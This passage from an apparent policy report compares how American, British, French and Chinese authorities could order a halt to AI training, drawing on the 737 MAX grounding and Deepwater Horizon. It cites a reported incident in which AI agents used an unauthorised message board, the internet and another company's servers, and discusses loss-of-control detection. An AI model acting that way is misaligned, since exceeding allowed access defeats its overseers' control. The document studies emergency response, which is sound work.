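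Aviation regulators have a better way to end a stop order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, before investigators had established the cause. The order had no end date, but airlines could fly the aircraft again after completing the required repairs and training. A French decree or British emergency regulations could likewise list tests that a developer must pass before resuming. At present, officials would have to devise those tests during the emergency.

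Haste also encourages officials to write orders too broadly. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, an American court suspended a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the ban treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government replaced it with another that had the same effect. A British or French government could also replace a defective order, but a developer might resume training in the meantime. China could stop a project fastest, but a developer there would be less likely to persuade a court to suspend the order. A halt based on bad information would therefore be harder to lift in China, and could do more lasting damage than in the other two systems.

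### Whether detection or the law takes longer

Sceptics of new legal powers could argue that saving a day on paperwork matters little if noticing the danger takes weeks, and the Hugging Face incident supports this view. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet in late May. The leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the discovery was. Although OpenAI owned the models and needed nobody's permission to stop them, it did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, about eight days after its agents had first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and nearly eight weeks after the team's discovery.

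Governments would usually find out even later, because detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*).

Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the technical means were usually missing for AI agents, while legal or institutional authority was mostly missing for informational, economic and societal harms. This suggests that new powers to give orders would help more in Case B than in Case C, although many of the incidents were far less serious than the emergencies considered here.

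Unclear authority delays the decision to stop a project. In the Monday scenario, British lawyers could lose a day arguing over whether an emergency was "about to occur". Somani and colleagues find no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and Perez finds binding requirements on stopping AI in only seven of 40 laws and other governance documents. Aviation regulators, by contrast, had clear authority over the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded it one day after the second crash, the EU after two days and the United States after three.

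American officials decided on the Fable order within about a day, even though their authority was very doubtful. They could act quickly because they had a familiar type of letter and one department that could send it. British ministers could gain some of the same speed by agreeing in advance who would sign emergency regulations.

Legal authority to inspect developers could also speed up detection, which in the Monday scenario could matter more than issuing the order any faster. If the warning came one day before the end of the run instead of ten, the cabinet decree in Paris and the regulations in London would both be too late on these estimates. That would leave a voluntary pause, a very quick order from a prefect, or a summons in Beijing.
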